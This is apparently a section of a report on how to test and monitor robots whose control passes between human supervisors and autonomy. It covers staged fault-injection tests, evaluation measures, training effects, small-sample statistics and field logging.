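NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly tests robots for emergency crews by dividing missions into simple tasks that anyone can set up cheaply and repeat. In NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), the operator always works without a direct view of the robot, and harder combinations of tasks follow the simple ones. A robot team can begin with tests like these and then test how control passes between people and robots.

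### A test plan

| Stage | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines | Run the whole job under pure teleoperation, pure autonomy and the planned arrangement | The planned arrangement does no better than one of the simpler ones |
| 2. Injected faults | Cause a known problem, such as covering a bar code or jamming a connector | The robot neither reports the fault nor stops |
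| 3. A second task | Give the supervisor other work while the faults continue | The supervisor misses requests or fixes the wrong problem |
| 4. Simultaneous requests | Cause faults on several robots within seconds, with the most dangerous one last | The robot in danger waits longer than its safe state lasts |
| 5. Lost link | Switch off the radio while a robot is driving, holding a load or in the middle of a handover | The robot breaks its lost-link policy or obeys old commands when contact returns |
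| 6. No answer | Have the supervisor ignore a request, or acknowledge it and walk away | The robot hands control to nobody or leaves its safe state |

Testers have to decide what counts as "pure" autonomy or teleoperation in the baselines. In Robinson and colleagues' undirected missions, an operator still checked the robots' reports, and a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot. In the assembly experiment, the teleoperators had to record which subtask they were doing because the software couldn't time them, and this may have slowed them slightly. A robot that can take control from a person needs one more baseline, in which only the person can switch control.

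For the second and third stages, Chiou developed disturbances that testers can repeat exactly, such as the sensor noise and picture puzzles in the EMICS experiments. In the Birmingham group's study of learning, each disturbance lasted 30 seconds and the two never overlapped, so either the person or the robot was always fit to take control. That favours any system that switches control between them. A real emergency could impair both at once, so some runs should combine the disturbances. Participants also knew that both disturbances were coming, which removed the element of surprise, as the group acknowledges.

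The last two stages mostly test fixed rules in the software, so cutting the link at 30 different moments is more useful than cutting it 30 times at the same moment.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The share of runs that finish the job to a set standard | How nearly the successful runs failed |
| Completion time | The time from start to finish, with time lost in failed runs reported too | Why a run was slow |
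| Number of switches | Changes of control per run, counted separately for each party that started them | Whether each change was necessary |
| Time to regain awareness | The time from an alert until the person correctly identifies the problem | Whether the person can then solve it |
| Wrong or refused takeovers | Takeovers that left the team worse off, and requests or overrides that the other party refused | Takeovers that should have happened but didn't |
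| NASA-TLX | The person's own ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance | Short periods of overload, if the person fills it in only at the end |
| Harm and near misses | Injuries, damage, emergency stops, and events that came within a set distance or time of causing harm | Dangers that nobody noticed |

Average times can be misleading. In the assembly experiment, one user's times fell into separate groups, with smooth runs in the fastest group and runs with more errors in the slower ones. An average of such times can fall between the groups, where it doesn't match the time of any run.

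Sellner and colleagues also point out that NASA-TLX doesn't capture boredom or frequent interruptions well. Their workload scores leave out failed runs, which were probably among the most stressful.

Wrong takeovers are hard to count because nobody can see what would have happened without them. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) solved this with a simulator. They showed 27 people the same recordings of a robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from that moment and measured how much more or less area the robot covered than it did alone.

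On average, interventions by experienced and intermediate users increased the area covered. Novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some made things worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced users' 6.8. Only 19 people gave ratings, and just five users were experienced, but the mismatch between novices' confidence and their results is reason enough not to rely on supervisors' own opinions of their takeovers.

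### How much training people need

The assembly project's novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training, so a short trial with beginners would mostly have measured their inexperience.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, the Birmingham study that compared human-initiative and mixed-initiative control over five identical runs, also shows how much people improve with practice. Its two groups of ten first trained for 20 to 25 minutes in a different arena. Before starting the runs, each participant had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without colliding, while coping with both disturbances.

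| | First run | Fifth run | A skilled experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative control | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Mixed-initiative control | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

Both groups improved by 3% to 4%, and differences between people shrank. In the human-initiative group, the standard deviation fell from 23.8 seconds to 6.1. After about an hour and a quarter, the participants were still slower than the skilled experimenter, so the study concludes that they hadn't reached their best. The experimenter did only one run under each arrangement, so those times are a rough guide to what that best would be.

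The mixed-initiative group also improved at the puzzles, from 6.6 correct answers before driving to 8.5 during the fifth run. The study suggests they had learned to rely on the switcher. But the other group started at 9.0 and ended at 9.4, so the mixed-initiative group may have just been catching up after a poor start.

The gains were small compared with the threefold gap in the assembly project, probably because the driving task was much easier. There was only one route, and the robot could drive most of it alone, while docking a beam by hand means controlling movement and rotation in three dimensions.

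The study makes several recommendations for experiments:

- Compare at most three arrangements, because people keep improving or get bored.
- If there are few participants, have each of them use every arrangement, in varying order.
- If each person uses only one arrangement, recruit many more people and assign them at random.
- Give everyone the same training, introduce one idea at a time, and if possible continue until performance levels off.
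- Match the training to the purpose. Comparing two systems calls for thorough training, but testing whether beginners can use one calls for very little.

The last recommendation matters most to a buyer. If farm workers will get half an hour of instruction, a trial with experts is a poor guide to how they will do. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi of NIST also call remote operators' skills "very perishable", so testers should bring some people back after a few months without practice. Some crews won't get proper training. At Fukushima, operators had to learn to open doors and cross rubble with robots during the emergency, while wearing protective clothing.

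### How little a small trial settles

In the assembly experiment, the robots alone succeeded in 18 of 24 runs (75%) and the teleoperators in 23 of 24 (96%). A Wilson interval shows how far the true rates could plausibly be from these results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula:

*[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the robots alone, the interval is (0.830 ± 0.191) / 1.160, or 55% to 88%. For the teleoperators, it is 80% to 99%. The interval of 53% to 90% in the earlier docking example comes from a more conservative method. Even ten successes in ten runs would give an interval of 72% to 100%.

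The two intervals overlap, but the rates may still differ. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one experiment in ten. Teleoperation was probably more reliable, but these runs don't establish it.

The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is approximately:

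*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

For true rates of 75% and 96%, this gives about 41 runs of each arrangement, or about 50 with Fisher's test. At the speeds in the experiment, 50 runs of each would take around 18 hours plus the time to reset the parts, which a laboratory could manage. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs, about 250 of each arrangement to tell 75% from 85% and about 1,100 to tell 75% from 80%.

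*RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robots, recommends at least 100 runs per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points, though it uses only ten itself. Even 100 runs would detect a rise in success rate from 75% to 85% less than half the time.

### Why two users are not enough

These calculations treat every run as independent, but only two people did the 24 teleoperated runs. If one of them was unusually careful, that affected 12 results. A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the data are worth:

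*effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

Here *m* is the number of runs per person, and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 24 runs are equivalent to only about 11 independent runs. More runs by the same two people could never raise that above 2 / 0.1, or 20. Reaching the equivalent of 50 would take nine people doing 12 runs each, or 17 people doing four each. With only two users, testers can't estimate *ρ* reliably.

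Researchers can easily overlook that repeated observations of the same person are not independent. Jiang and colleagues seem to have analyzed 108 interventions by 27 people as though 108 different people had made them, which makes the differences between novices and experts look more certain than they are. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot tests where each job depends on the state the last one left. It recommends treating the whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence between jobs, but notes that a common correction can be unreliable with few runs.

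### Getting more from each run

Testers can save runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, but repeating an ordinary significance test after every run produces too many false positives. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a method that allows for early stopping. The testers start a running total at 1, run the old and new arrangements once each, and multiply the total by:

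*1 + ξ × (new result − old result)*

Each result is between 0 and 1, and the software sets the weight *ξ* from earlier runs. The testers can declare the new arrangement better if the total reaches 20. If the new arrangement isn't better, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

For example, with *ξ* fixed at 0.5, the total rises by half whenever only the new arrangement succeeds and halves whenever only the old one does. Eight results of the first kind and none of the second would be enough.

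The method also works with partial scores, such as the share of docking steps completed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that takes 80 trials to establish when each trial is scored only as a success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. The score has to reflect what matters, though, so a run that completes nine of ten steps and then drops a beam on someone shouldn't score 90%.

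### From the laboratory to the field

The Birmingham group ran its learning study in a simulator, partly to avoid changes in lighting and unpredictable radio failures. Avoiding them makes a comparison fairer, but a rescue crew has to work in these conditions. In earlier tests, the group's system for switching control, EMICS, lost its apparent advantage when testing moved from a simulator to a real building.

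Simulation is still the cheapest way to test hundreds of faults. Testers can then repeat a sample with real robots and check whether the same cases fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real and simulated trials in this way. The method can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated.

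Tests also become less like real use when project members act as operators. Sellner and colleagues used project members, and this still happens. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025), the remote operator was the system's developer. Developers know which faults are likely and what the software will do next. They can reasonably stand in for specialists with months of practice, but the people who will use the system should do the final tests.

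### Failures too rare to see

After 24 runs without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 12% per run, at 95% confidence. Comparisons of rare events provide even weaker evidence. Robinson and colleagues report that safety-related events were 34% less frequent when an operator directed the robots, but the comparison was two events against three, the most even split possible with five events.

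Injecting faults saves testers from waiting for them to happen. Suppose a sensor fails once in 1,000 hours, and the robot responds safely to 60 out of 60 injected failures. The chance of an unsafe response is then at most about 5%, so this fault should cause a dangerous event no more than once in 20,000 hours. Showing the same thing through ordinary operation would take about 60,000 hours without such an event.

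Fault injection works only for faults that someone has thought of, and only if the injected fault resembles the real one. The Predator crash combined a frozen console, a lever in the wrong position and a skipped checklist, and testing each separately might not have revealed the danger. For combinations that nobody foresees, the best protection is a safe state that doesn't depend on knowing the cause, along with good records once the team is in service.

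### What to log, and when to redesign

The software should log every step of each handover with the time, who or what started it, and the reason. It should also record what the supervisor's screen showed, the commands from both the supervisor and the robot, the state of the radio link, how many other robots were waiting, and the software version. Supervisors should be able to add near misses to the log without fear of punishment, or they will leave out the most useful ones.

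The team should decide before service begins which results will require a change. Otherwise, it will be tempting to explain each one away.

| What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone was hurt, or a robot left its safe state without permission | Stop every robot that uses the same software until engineers find and fix the cause |
| People often notice failures before the robots report them | Improve failure detection, or give each supervisor fewer robots |
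| Some waits for help last more than half as long as the robot can stay safe | Add supervisors or remove robots |
| Control often goes back within a few seconds of a switch | Change the rule for switching |
| Supervisors often start by fixing the wrong problem | Change what the screen shows, then retest awareness |
| Robots ask for help much more often than in trials | Look for changes in the site or the robots, and repeat the fault tests |

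"Much more often" should be defined with a number. If the trials suggest 50 requests in 100 hours and the requests are independent, chance alone would produce 65 or more only about 2% of the time. But a single muddy week could cause many related requests, so a count of 65 should lead first to an inspection, and to a redesign only if the cause is likely to persist.

A new software version should go through the injected-fault, lost-link and no-answer tests again even if the log shows no problems, because the code that handles those situations may not run for months in normal service.
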